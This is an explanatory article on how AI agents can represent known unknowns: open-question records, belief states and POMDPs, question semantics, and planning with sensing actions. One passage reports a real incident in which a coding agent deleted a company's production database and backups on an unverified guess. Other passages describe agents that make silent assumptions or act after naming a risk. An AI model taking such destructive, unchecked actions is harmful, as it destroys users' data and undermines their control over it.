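# Representing Known Unknowns Explicitly in AI Agent Planning

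## What it means to represent a known unknown

A known unknown is something an agent can recognise that it does not know. In artificial intelligence the term matters mainly for planning, which means choosing actions to get from the present situation to a goal. Planners rarely start with every fact they need. When a fact is missing, a planner can guess and carry on, or it can record an *open question*, one that still has two or more possible answers, and make the plan depend on the answer. Work on this in automated planning, databases and requirements engineering is decades older than today's language models. It has a new use now that those models take actions. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) lists costly bookings, changes to databases and irreversible commands among them.

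Suppose a company's server is running out of disk space, and an employee tells an AI agent to free some by deleting an old backup. The agent lacks three facts. It does not know whether the backup is the only copy of some customer records, but it could find out by scanning the company's other storage. It does not know how long the company must keep such records, and only the employee can tell it. It also does not know whether tonight's job to copy the current records to a second server will succeed, and neither does anyone else yet.

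An agent that works by *silent assumption* assumes a value for something unknown without recording the assumption. It lists the disk's contents, finds a large file with a five-year-old date, deletes it and reports how many gigabytes it freed. It has assumed that another copy exists, that the retention period has run out and that the copying job will work. These assumptions may well be right, but they appear nowhere in the log or the report, so the employee can't correct them. If a customer's records turn out to be missing next month, whoever investigates will see that the file was deleted but not why.

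The job takes longer when the agent records its open questions. It writes down the three questions and notes that the delete step depends on each. It starts the scan (assuming the scan is worth running), asks the employee about retention, and schedules a check for the morning, when the copying job will have finished. Meanwhile it clears temporary files, which depends on none of the answers and may free enough space for the night. If the employee replies "seven years", the agent removes the deletion from its plan and looks for space elsewhere.

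In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and every backup at PocketOS, which runs a rental management platform, causing a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent, which ran Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it met an obstacle and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that when the company's founder asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and added "I didn't verify". A model's later account of its own reasoning is weak evidence about what produced the action, but the agent described an ordinary gap in its knowledge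 that a lookup could probably have filled.

### States, plans and agents

A *state* is a description of everything about the world, at one moment, that matters to the task: which files sit on which disks, what the retention rules require, whether the copying job has run. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that should turn the present state into one that meets the goal, sometimes with branches for different findings. *Partial observability* is the condition in which the agent's observations do not reveal the whole state. The backup agent can see the file's name, size and date. A world with a second copy and a world without one look identical to it, and deletion is harmless in one and a disaster in the other. (Planners in the probabilistic tradition assign each such possible state a probability.)

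An agent that knows it is missing facts must choose how far ahead to plan. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a conservative style, in which a language model plans only from observed facts and extends the plan as new observations come in. The alternative is to commit at once to a complete plan for reaching the goal. Unless it includes branches, a complete plan must assume, explicitly or implicitly, a value for every missing fact it depends on.

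An *LLM agent* is a large language model in a loop: it chooses an action, such as a call to a software tool, reads the result and chooses again. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) treats one turn of the loop as a mapping from what the model receives to what it returns:

$$(\text{goal}, \text{history}, \text{latest observation}) \longrightarrow (\text{reasoning}, \text{action}, \text{uncertainty signals})$$

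The goal is a sentence or two of ordinary language, and the history contains the earlier turns. Part of the prompt specifies which uncertainty signals the model should give, and the model returns them as a list of numbers between 0 and 1.

The formula has no separate place for a question. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) describes the usual LLM agent as a model run repeatedly on a growing text log of past actions and observations. In such an agent, an unknown is at best recorded as a sentence in the history or as a slightly different number among the signals.

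The *harness* is the software around the model that assembles its context, runs its tools and can enforce rules. It matters here because it can block a command outright, whereas a sentence in the log can only influence what the model does next. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on tasks with information left out, therefore compares harnesses as well as models.

### Unknowns as first-class objects

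An unknown is a *first-class object* when a system can store it, inspect it, pass it on and reason about it directly. The phrase comes from programming language theory. *Fundamental Concepts in Programming Languages* (Strachey, 1967) compared numbers with procedures in the language ALGOL. A program could assign a number to a variable, use it in an expression or pass it to a procedure, but a procedure could appear only in a procedure call, as the operation or an argument. So a programmer could write an expression that picked one of two numbers depending on whether $x$ exceeded 1, but had no correct way to pick sine or cosine by the same test and then apply it to $x$.

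A doubt in an agent's reasoning text is second-class in much the same way. If the model writes at step 4 that it is unsure whether another copy of the backup exists, it may or may not take account of that sentence at step 9. No program can fetch the doubts that bear on the delete command, pass one to a scanning tool, or count how many remain. If each doubt is an entry in a data structure, a few lines of code can do all of this, and the harness can block the delete command while any question attached to it stays open. A plain notes file is somewhere in between, because the model can reread and edit it but the harness cannot act on it unless the file has a format it can parse.

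Most of the agents reviewed in *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2025) do not go this far. The paper covers proactive systems, which act without being asked. It reports that these systems treat uncertainty as confidence over variables already in their model of the task, and lack a "first-class representation of what is missing".

### What a record can hold

An *open-question record* is a stored entry for one open question. For the backup, the three records might look like this:

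| Field | Other copies | Retention | Tonight's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this the only copy of any customer record? | How long must the company keep these records? | Will the copying job succeed? |
| Possible answers | Yes; no | Any number of years | Success; partial success; failure |
| Steps that depend on it | Delete the backup | Delete the backup | Delete the backup |
| Ways to answer it | Scan the other storage | Ask | Read the job's log in the morning |
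| Who can answer it | The agent, with a scanning tool | The employee | Nobody until the job ends |
| Status | Open, scan running | Open, awaiting a reply | Open until morning |

The field for dependent steps is easy to overlook but important. It lets an agent with an open question continue with steps that don't depend on the answer, such as clearing temporary files. Without this field, the agent would have to either halt everything or carry out every step despite the open question.

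Several agent designs from 2026 keep some version of these fields, and they differ most in how they handle status. *StateWise* (2026) classifies the stored records an action depends on as valid, defective or unresolved. An unresolved record includes a note of the missing evidence and prevents the action. In *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), a work item is open, blocked or completed, keeps links to its evidence, and can reopen after completion. The copying job would fit "blocked", because the agent can do nothing about it before morning.

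Recording where an answer came from also helps. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes a ledger of what a user and a personal assistant have agreed. Each entry includes who proposed it, and the assistant's proposals stay pending until the user accepts them. This guards against an agent later treating a guess in its notes as an instruction, which is a common error.

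A question can be open because evidence is missing or because the evidence conflicts. For example, one inventory may list a second copy of the backup while another does not. *Omni-Decision* (2026), a planner for questions that call for several kinds of media, records conflicts separately from missing evidence. Its ledger at step $t$ is $S_t = \{U_t, F_t, E_t, C_t\}$, where $U_t$ holds the evidence still needed, $F_t$ the slots for facts and calculations, $E_t$ the confirmed evidence with its sources, and $C_t$ the contradictions still to be reconciled. The planner cannot answer while any contradiction remains in $C_t$.

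### Confidence scores and stated assumptions

Agents often carry uncertainty as a single number, e.g. 0.7 that the backup is safe to delete. Anyone who receives only this number cannot tell what the agent is unsure about. Suppose deletion is safe only if another copy exists, the retention period is over and the copying job succeeds. An agent that is 70% sure another copy exists and certain of the rest arrives at 0.7, and so does an agent that is 70% sure the retention period is over and certain of the rest. If a scan then finds a second copy, the first agent moves to 1, while the second stays at 0.7 and should have asked the employee about retention instead.

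*LProp* (2026) argues that a score passed on alone does not convey the alternatives a later step would need to revise the judgment. If a handoff drops the uncertainty altogether, later steps may treat a tentative judgment as a reliable premise. The paper also notes that detailed descriptions of uncertainty make the model's input longer and more expensive. Scores are compact and remain useful for deciding which question to look into first, but they do not replace the questions themselves.

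Stating an assumption ("I have assumed a retention period of five years") is clearly better than making it silently. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang et al., 2026) profiled 18 models on 86 everyday tasks and found that most GPT and Claude models state their assumptions, while Qwen and Google's models often fill in missing information without asking or saying so. It gives the example of a user who relies on public transport and books accommodation from a travel plan before finding out that the plan requires a car.

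But an agent that states an assumption has settled on one answer and gone ahead with it. When a question is open, at least two answers remain possible and some step waits for the answer. If the agent doesn't state its assumption about five years until the final report, the backup is already gone. An assumption can be a sensible way to close a question, provided the record shows that the answer was assumed. Yang and Wang (2026), in *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release*, built an agent that turns an engineer's written brief into a formal specification of supports, loads and materials, which then goes through 13 automatic checks. The specification does not record why each field holds its value, so a load that the engineer stated looks the same as one that the agent supplied, and in their tests the wrong specifications passed the checks.

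### Unknown unknowns

American defence officials and contractors used the terms "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" in the 1960s. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made them famous on 12 February 2002, when a reporter asked him about reports that no evidence linked Iraq to supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. According to CNN's transcript, *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), he distinguished known unknowns from unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know", and said the latter were the difficult ones.

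Open-question records cover only known unknowns. Suppose the old backup also contains the only key to some encrypted archives, and neither the agent nor the employee has thought of this. The list has no entry for the key, so no step waits for it. Kaur and colleagues observe that uncertainty estimates and clarifying questions "have no object to operate on" in such a case. The list may even do some harm, since an agent that has closed all three of its questions can easily assume the list is complete.

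Protection against unknown unknowns has to come from precautions that work even when the agent hasn't identified the danger, such as a delay before a deletion becomes final. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that after the PocketOS incident, the cloud provider, Railway, restored the lost data and extended its 48-hour delayed-delete policy to more cases. Investigation also turns some unknown unknowns into known unknowns. If the scan for other copies happens to turn up a key file, the agent can add a fourth question to its list.

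### Noticing, keeping open, closing

To handle a known unknown, an agent must notice that information is missing, keep treating it as unresolved until the answer is available, and resolve it at the right time. Success at one is a poor predictor of success at the others, so the evidence for each should be considered separately.

An agent may lack information about what a request means. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when its wording and the available context do not determine a single intended course of action. For example, "Delete an old backup" may be underspecified unless the agent's context includes the company's retention rules and backup list. An agent may also lack information about its environment. *ACCORD* (2026) describes agents that find a note or document but, without reading it, write code for a format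 they have assumed. The agent in Yang and Wang's study made the opposite error. Once it could ask questions, it asked many about briefs that already stated everything.

An agent that notices an unknown may still act as if it were resolved. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) collects earlier findings, including that models often flag an ambiguity when asked about it but otherwise answer directly, and that after naming a risk, agents often act anyway. An experiment that asks a model "is anything missing here?" therefore measures only whether the model notices.

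An agent has to judge when to close a known unknown and what evidence is enough to close it. *LHAW* (2026) lists recognising that information is missing separately from asking only when the answer is worth the interruption, and finds that current agents lack robust mechanisms for both. An agent that closes the retention question too early is guessing, while one that never closes it keeps asking the employee about something she has already answered as the disk fills up. *StateWise* requires that a reply or observation concern the same record and scope as the gap that prompted it, so "Yes, go ahead" about last year's backup does not settle anything about this one. The agent may also need to reopen a closed question. If the morning log shows success but a later check finds the new copy corrupt, it should reopen the question about the copying job, though this helps only if it has not yet deleted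 the backup.

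## Belief states and the questions they leave open

To settle a question on good evidence, an agent has to track what that evidence rules out. In planning research, agents do this with a *belief state*, which represents either the world states still possible given the agent's observations or the probability of each.

Suppose each of the backup agent's three unknowns has a yes/no answer: whether another copy exists, whether the retention period is over, and whether tonight's job will succeed. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible worlds, and deleting the backup is safe in only one of them. The simpler kind of belief state is the set of worlds the agent has not ruled out. It starts with all eight, and if the scan finds another copy, the agent rules out the four worlds without one. The other kind is a probability distribution, which gives each world a number between 0 and 1, with the eight numbers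 adding up to 1.

A set of possible states is enough if the plan must be guaranteed to work. The exact probabilities then make no difference, as Rintanen points out in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (2004). But an agent that must weigh a likely gain against an unlikely disaster needs them.

### Predict, then correct

The standard probabilistic model is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, pictures a frog jumping between lily pads in fog. It can gather clues about where it is before each jump, but it can't be certain which pad it is on. Formally, a POMDP is a tuple

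$$(S, A, T, R, \Omega, O)$$

- $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions.
- $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$.
- $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations.
- $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to $s'$.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent tries to maximize its expected reward over time, usually giving less weight to later rewards.

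The agent never sees $s$ itself. It keeps a belief $b$, where $b(s)$ is the probability that the state is $s$, and revises it after every action. It begins by predicting where the action has probably led:

$$\bar b(s') = \sum_{s \in S} T(s,a,s')\, b(s)$$

Then it corrects the prediction in the light of the observation $o$:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\bar b(s')}{\sum_{s'' \in S} O(s'',a,o)\,\bar b(s'')}$$

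The numerator favours states in which $o$ was likely, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give an example in which an agent is in one of four squares in a row. It can recognise the third square, which is the goal, but the other three look the same. When it tries to move east or west, it goes the opposite way one time in ten, and it stays put if a wall blocks it. At first it considers the three ordinary squares equally likely. It then tries to move east and does not see the goal. The prediction step gives the four squares probabilities of about 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30. The correction step sets the third probability to 0, since the agent would have seen the goal there, and rescales the others to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45.

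An agent that skipped the prediction step would learn nothing from this move. Its old belief already gave the goal a probability of zero, so ruling out the goal would leave the other three squares at a third each. *Belief-State Engine* acknowledges that the algorithm in an earlier version of the paper left out that step, which gives wrong beliefs whenever an action can change the state.

The belief is a *sufficient statistic* of the agent's history, meaning that once the agent has computed it correctly, more detail about past actions and observations would not improve its estimate of the current state. This follows from the Markov assumption that the past affects the future only through the present state. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore lead to the same predictions about the future. Monahan credits Striebel with proving that the belief is sufficient for a wide class of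 control problems. At about the same time, Aoki and Åström, in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965), formulated versions of the problem with a limited number of steps.

A planner can therefore treat the belief as the state and choose actions by the expected reward $\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$. Kaelbling and colleagues concede that this looks strange, because the agent seems to earn a reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that a correct model produces correct probabilities and therefore a correct expected reward, but this defence fails if the model is wrong.

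### The Tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with an agent facing two closed doors. A tiger is behind one and a prize is behind the other. The agent's reward is +10 for opening the prize door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening, which correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem starts again with the tiger behind a random door.

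The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 for each side. If it opens a door at once, it can expect $(10 - 100)/2 = -45$. Suppose it listens and hears a growl on the left. Its belief that the tiger is on the left rises to 0.85, and opening the right door is now worth

$$0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$$

So an agent that is 85% sure should still not open the door. A second growl on the left raises the belief to

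$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2 + 0.15^2} \approx 0.97$$

and the value of opening the right door to about +6.7.

| Growls heard | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected value of opening the right door |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −45 |
| Left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Left, left | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| Left, left, left | 0.99 | +9.4 |

If the agent has only one action left, it should open a door when it believes with probability above 0.90 that the tiger is behind the other one, because the expected reward for opening is then higher than the −1 for listening. Over the long run, the best policy is to listen until the agent has heard two more growls from one side than from the other. If listening were right only 65% of the time, the agent would need a lead of five.

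A growl on the left and a growl on the right cancel out, so "left, right, left, left" leads to the same belief as "left, left". The agent only needs to remember the difference between the two counts, which is a simple example of a sufficient statistic.

A POMDP does not separate actions that gain information, such as listening, from actions that change the world, and as Kaelbling and colleagues note, most actions do some of both. The agent listens because the numbers in $O$ and $R$ make listening the best choice. In principle, then, an agent with a POMDP and enough computing power can work out when to investigate an unknown without anyone writing the unknown down as a question.

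### Ignorance without questions

The Tiger agent's memory is a single number. Anyone who inspects it can tell that the open question is "Where is the tiger?", but only because the model's designer chose "left" and "right" as the two states.

Recovering a question is harder in the backup example, where the belief state is a list of eight probabilities, none of which is about the retention period alone. To check whether that question is still open, a program has to pick out the four worlds in which the period is over and add up their probabilities. The same eight numbers leave many other questions open, such as whether exactly two of the three answers are yes. The list also lacks the other fields of an open-question record, such as dependent steps and status.

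Raising a question does not change a belief state either. If the employee wonders aloud whether the backup is the only copy, the same worlds remain possible. In *Grounded Continuation*, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a program that checks long conversations with language models. The program removes worlds from its set of possible worlds when someone reports an observation, but when someone asks a question, it adds the question to a queue and leaves the set unchanged.

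### Questions as partitions

To look up its open questions, an agent therefore needs more than its belief state. In semantics, the study of meaning, the philosopher Charles Hamblin made the precise proposal in 1973 that a question is a choice between its possible answers. Each answer is a proposition, which here means the set of worlds in which a statement is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* objects that this does not explain what makes something a possible answer. If someone asks who is coming to dinner, "Paul", "only Paul and Nina", "some girls from my class" and "I don't know" are all natural replies. Hamblin's theory accepts only the first, and according to the entry there is no clear reason to single it out.

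Groenendijk and Stokhof (1990), in *Partitioning Logical Space*, count only complete answers, such as "only Paul and Nina". Exactly one complete answer is true in each world, so the answers form a *partition* of the possible worlds, which is a division into non-empty cells that do not overlap and together include every world. A yes/no question has two cells, while "How long must the company keep these records?" has one for every possible period.

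Let $Q$ be a question in this sense and $J$ the set of worlds that the agent still considers possible. Then

$$Q \text{ is open in } J \iff J \text{ overlaps at least two cells of } Q$$

and the agent has answered $Q$ once $J$ lies inside a single cell. Information that rules out some cells but leaves more than one is a partial answer. With this definition, a program can test any question against a belief state, provided that someone has supplied the partition.

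For a belief state with probabilities, the natural equivalent is to call a question open if at least two cells have a probability above zero. By this standard, the Tiger agent never closes its question. It can hear a growl from either door wherever the tiger is, so its belief approaches 1 but never reaches it, and it opens a door while the question is still open. How sure it must be depends on the penalty for finding the tiger. If that penalty were 1,000 instead of 100, the probability needed to open a door on the last step would rise from 0.90 to about 0.99. A record that only marks the question as closed would omit how sure the agent had been, which the agent would need to know if it later faced a larger penalty.

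### How one answer settles another question

A complete answer to "Who walks in the garden?" also answers "Does Mary walk in the garden?" Groenendijk and Stokhof say that one question *entails* another when every complete answer to the first also completely answers the second. If the agent knows that the backup is five years old, then "How long must the company keep these records?" entails "Is the retention period over?" The reverse is not true, so the yes/no question takes less information to answer, and its answer is all the agent needs for the deletion. An employee who remembers only that the period is "well over five years" can answer the yes/no question completely but the question about length only partly.

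Sometimes only one of the possible answers to a question makes another question unnecessary. "Is it safe to delete the backup?" divides the eight worlds into one where it is safe and seven where it isn't. If the scan finds no other copy, deletion is unsafe in all four remaining worlds, and the agent can drop it without asking anyone about retention. If the scan does find a copy, the agent still has to ask. This is a reason to run the scan first when it takes little time or compute.

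The agent's background knowledge can also link questions. Suppose it knows that exactly one of two servers holds a second copy. Only two worlds are possible, so searching one server settles the question about both. Planners that instead mark each fact as true, false or unknown would list two unrelated unknowns here. Kaelbling and colleagues say this representation handles correlated uncertainty badly.

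Some questions are not partitions, because their answers can overlap. One example is "If the copying job fails, will someone rerun it tomorrow?" On a common reading of "if", both "if it fails, yes" and "if it fails, no" are true in a world where the job succeeds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that denying the condition, as in "It didn't fail", removes the issue without resolving it as the asker intended. A plain partition cannot represent the difference between removing an issue and resolving it. This suggests that an agent's records should have a status such as "no longer applies" alongside "answered".

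Questions with several acceptable answers are also awkward. An agent restoring a file needs to find only one copy, and "there is one on server A" and "there is one on server B" may both be true. *Inquisitive semantics* handles such cases by identifying a question with the information that would resolve it. It represents a question as a collection of sets of worlds, and knowing that the actual world is in any one of these sets is enough to resolve the question. If a set belongs to the collection, so do all its subsets, because a resolved question stays resolved when someone learns more. Ciardelli (2017), in *Question Meaning = Resolution Conditions*, argues that this approach keeps the elegance and explanatory power of partitions while covering more kinds of question. It also suits agents well, since an agent can record what information would be enough without listing every complete answer.

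### The cost of full belief states

Ten yes/no unknowns can be listed as ten open questions, but they make $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible worlds. A belief state can be any non-empty set of those worlds, so there are $2^{1024} - 1$ possible belief states, a number with 309 digits. There are infinitely many probability distributions over the same worlds. Rintanen notes that, in general, $n$ yes/no variables give $2^n$ states and $2^{2^n}$ sets of states.

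Storing one belief state over ten unknowns is easy, since a set takes only 1,024 bits. Planning is harder because each action and observation can lead to a different belief state, and the planner may have to consider a great many. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that an agent that always sees the state can compute its best policy in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. With partial observability, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time method exists for such problems, though nobody has proved it.

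Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that even after unlimited advance computation, an agent most likely cannot carry out an optimal policy with polynomial time and memory while it acts. The agent in the Tiger problem needs only a counter, but many problems have no such shortcut.

Planners usually describe a problem by its variables and do not list its states, which makes the description much shorter and the problem correspondingly harder relative to its size. Rintanen studied this case. The task is to decide whether any plan exists that is sure to reach the goal:

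| What the planner faces | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Known starting state, predictable actions | PSPACE-complete |
| Unpredictable actions, state always visible | EXP-complete (exponential time) |
| Uncertain state, no observations | EXPSPACE-complete (exponential memory) |
| Uncertain state, some observations | 2-EXP-complete (doubly exponential time) |

The last row is *contingent planning*, in which the plan branches on what the agent finds out, as the backup agent's must. Rintanen was the first to establish its complexity. Planning over sets of states instead of single states takes exponentially more memory, and letting the plan branch makes the problem harder still. Every algorithm's running time grows doubly exponentially on the hardest contingent problems, and unlike the PSPACE result, this does not depend on any unproved assumption about complexity classes.

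Accepting some risk of failure makes the general problem harder. Rintanen reports that if a plan only has to succeed with a probability of at least, say, 90%, no algorithm can decide for every problem whether such a plan exists, even when the agent makes no observations. A longer plan might always be slightly more likely to succeed, and there is no general limit on the length of the plans the planner would have to consider.

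These results describe the worst cases, and people do solve useful POMDPs. *Belief-State Engine* lists several approximate methods. Some compute values only for a representative sample of the beliefs the agent could reach, and one simulates random futures from the current belief. Other planners save work by storing only known facts, but they lose links like the one between the two servers.

### Possibilities outside the model

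Even unlimited computing power would not let an agent account for a possibility that its model leaves out. Monahan notes that a POMDP assumes the agent knows every element of the model and lacks only the current state. If a world is not in $S$, it has no term in the prediction or the correction, and no observation can give it any probability.

Suppose that both doors in the Tiger problem hide tigers, and that a growl is equally likely to come from either side. The agent's model assumes there is only one tiger, and the agent calculates its beliefs correctly from that model. It listens until it has heard two more growls from one side than the other, which takes four growls on average. It then opens the door with fewer growls, 97% sure of a reward, and finds a tiger every time.

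In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin use *unawareness* to mean an agent's failure to think of such an unknown unknown. They are concerned with advanced AI systems that commit to a strategy before thinking of everything relevant. They argue that when an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it can't handle the discovery with an ordinary Bayesian update. It needs a new *prior*, or set of starting probabilities, and should choose the one it ought to have started with, judging by what it is aware of now.

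Suppose the Tiger agent has heard two growls on the left when it realises there could be two tigers. It decides it should have started with a probability of 0.2 for two tigers and 0.4 for each of the other cases. If it reruns the update on both growls from there, the probability of two tigers is about 0.14, and the value of opening the right door falls from +6.7 to −8.6.

To redo the update, the agent needs its record of the growls. Under the old model, "left, left" and "left, right, left, left" led to the same belief, so the difference between them seemed safe to forget. Under the new model, the probability that there are two tigers is about 0.14 after the first sequence and 0.25 after the second. A belief is a sufficient statistic only while the model stays the same, so an agent has good reason to keep a log of its observations even when its belief state appears to make the log redundant.

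A popular alternative is *reverse Bayesianism*, which Macé and colleagues trace to Karni and Vierø among others. When the agent discovers a new possibility, it scales down the probabilities of the old ones to make room but keeps the ratios between them. If it considered a tiger on the left 32 times as likely as one on the right, it still does. The rule does not determine how probable the new possibility is. Macé and colleagues also cite objections by Mahtani and by Steele and Stefánsson, who argue that discovering a possibility can itself be evidence about the old ones. For example, if the backup agent discovers that the company keeps encrypted archives, it has some reason to think that the company also keeps second copies, so the old ratio should change. A full solution would be a procedure that sets priors for any set of possibilities, but Macé and colleagues expect it would often take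 too much computation.

He and colleagues make awareness growth a separate operation from observations and questions in their conversation checker. It adds a new proposition and splits each world into one where the proposition is true and one where it is false. If the backup agent learned that the old backup might contain the only key to some archives, its eight worlds would become sixteen. The checker performs this operation when it interprets what a speaker has said, so somebody in the conversation has to think of the possibility first.

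## Planners that store what they know and what they could find out

A planner can avoid most of these worlds by reasoning directly about the agent's knowledge. It stores statements about what the agent knows and describes each action partly by what the agent will know afterwards. Moore (1985), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, observed that nearly all planning systems of the time assumed complete knowledge. Without that assumption, an agent must check that it has the information as well as the physical means to carry out a plan, and it must work out how to get any information it lacks. For example, almost anyone is physically able to dial the combination of a safe, but it would be misleading to say that they can open the safe this way if they don't know the combination. If it is written on a piece of paper, they can read it and then dial.

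Moore's main idea is that to carry out an action, an agent must know which action it is. Someone may know that calling Smith means dialling Smith's number but not know whether the number is 221-1111 or 221-1112. Similarly, an agent can follow "if P, do this, otherwise do that" only if it knows whether P is true. Son and Baral (2001), in *Formalizing sensing actions*, illustrate this with a door that jams if anyone pushes it while it is locked. The plan "if the door is unlocked, push it; otherwise flip the lock and push" would work in every possible world, but an agent that doesn't know whether the door is locked can't follow it. A usable plan has to begin with a *sensing action*, one taken to gain information, which in this case is checking the lock.

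### Knowing that, knowing whether and knowing the value

Let $K(\varphi)$ mean that the agent knows $\varphi$, i.e. that $\varphi$ is true in every world the agent considers possible. Planners use three kinds of knowledge built from this:

| Kind | Formula | Backup example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that | $K(\varphi)$ | The agent knows that another copy exists |
| Knowing whether | $K(\varphi) \lor K(\neg\varphi)$ | It knows that another copy exists, or knows that none does |
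| Knowing the value | $\exists v\, K(f = v)$ | For some number of years, it knows that this is the retention period |

An agent that knows whether $\varphi$ is true has the answer to a yes/no question, and one that knows the value of $f$ has the answer to "What is $f$?"

The order of the symbols in the last formula matters. $K(\exists v\, f = v)$ means only that the agent knows there is some retention period, and the backup agent knows that from the start. To know the value, it must be able to identify the number. Moore points out that if you ask for John's telephone number, the answer "Mary's telephone number" tells you what it is only if you already know Mary's. Similarly, if the employee replies "the same as for invoices", an agent that doesn't know the rule for invoices still doesn't know the retention period.

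Knowing whether is a useful category for planning ahead, even though an agent that knows whether another copy exists also knows which answer is right. Before the scan, the agent can't predict what it will find, but it can predict that it will know whether another copy exists, so it can plan a branch for each answer.

Son and Baral credit Moore with the first formal treatment of sensing actions. Scherl and Levesque later adapted it to the situation calculus, a logic in which a situation is the result of a sequence of actions. Here $K(s', s)$, with two arguments, means that an agent in situation $s$ thinks it might be in $s'$, and $do(a, s)$ is the situation after action $a$. For an action that senses whether $f$ is true, the rule is

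$$K(s'', do(\mathit{sense}_f, s)) \equiv \exists s'\,\big(K(s', s) \land s'' = do(\mathit{sense}_f, s') \land (f(s') \equiv f(s))\big)$$

After sensing $f$, the agent keeps the situations that agree with the real one about $f$ and drops the others. Scherl and Levesque proved that sensing actions change only the agent's knowledge. This is a cleaner division than in a POMDP, where most actions change both the agent's knowledge and the world, but the rule assumes that the sensor is always right. In the Tiger problem, a planner that used this rule would treat the tiger's location as known after one growl, when the chance of opening the wrong door is still 15%.

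Agents often sense one thing in order to learn another. In Moore's example, someone dips litmus paper into a liquid to find out whether it is acidic. To draw the conclusion, they must know the paper's colour, that the test has taken place, and how the colour depends on the acidity. Someone who walks in and finds red litmus paper on a table learns nothing about any liquid. Similarly, the backup agent can use a log that ends in "success" to check tonight's copying job only if it knows which job wrote the log and what "success" means for that job. Moore wanted a theory from which a planner could infer that an action would serve as a test, so that nobody had to list the tests in advance.

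### True, false and everything else

These definitions still refer to sets of possible worlds, so a planner that applies them directly has to deal with all the belief states of the previous section. Son and Baral proposed a much smaller representation, the *approximate state*

$$\langle T, F \rangle$$

where $T$ is the set of facts the agent knows to be true and $F$ the set it knows to be false. Any fact in neither set is unknown. Each fact therefore has three possible statuses, and ten facts give $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ approximate states, compared with $2^{1024} - 1$ sets of possible worlds.

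When the agent takes an ordinary action, the simplest version of the method updates the two sets as follows:

$$T' = (T \cup \text{facts that must become true}) \setminus \text{facts that may become false}$$
$$F' = (F \cup \text{facts that must become false}) \setminus \text{facts that may become true}$$

A fact must change if the agent knows that the conditions for the change are met, and it may change unless the agent knows they are not.

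Suppose the backup agent tracks three facts: whether another copy of the records exists, whether it has deleted the backup, and whether the records are lost. Deleting the backup makes "deleted" true, and makes "lost" true if there is no other copy. At first the agent knows that "deleted" and "lost" are false:

$$\langle \varnothing, \{\text{deleted}, \text{lost}\} \rangle$$

If the agent deletes the backup right away, "deleted" must become true and "lost" may become true. The result is $\langle \{\text{deleted}\}, \varnothing \rangle$. The agent used to know that the records were safe, but its own action has left it uncertain.

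A sensing action leads to one approximate state for each possible result. If the agent scans the other storage first, it will be in one of two:

$$\langle \{\text{other copy}\}, \{\text{deleted}, \text{lost}\} \rangle \quad\text{or}\quad \langle \varnothing, \{\text{other copy}, \text{deleted}, \text{lost}\} \rangle$$

In the first, deleting the backup can't make "lost" true, and the agent ends up knowing that the records are safe. In the second, it knows that deletion would lose them. The planner can work this out before the scan runs.

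Tu, Son and Baral (2006), in *Reasoning and Planning with Sensing Actions, Incomplete Information, and Static Causal Laws*, showed that finding a conditional plan with this kind of approximation is NP-complete. That is hard in the worst case, but a computer can at least check a proposed plan quickly. With full sets of possible worlds, the problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, one level higher, because even the check may involve a huge number of worlds. (These results are for plans of limited length, which is why they are so much milder than Rintanen's.)

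### What the approximation loses

Suppose the agent has to restore some records and knows that they are on server A or server B, but not which. Restoring from the wrong server does nothing. The agent can restore from A and then from B, which works in both possible worlds and needs no sensing.

A planner that uses $\langle T, F \rangle$ can't prove that this plan works, because it treats "on A" and "on B" as two unrelated unknowns. It starts with "restored" in $F$. The first restore may have made "restored" true, so the planner removes it from $F$ but can't add it to $T$. The second restore changes nothing, because its condition for success is also unknown. "Restored" is still unknown at the end, so the planner rejects the plan.

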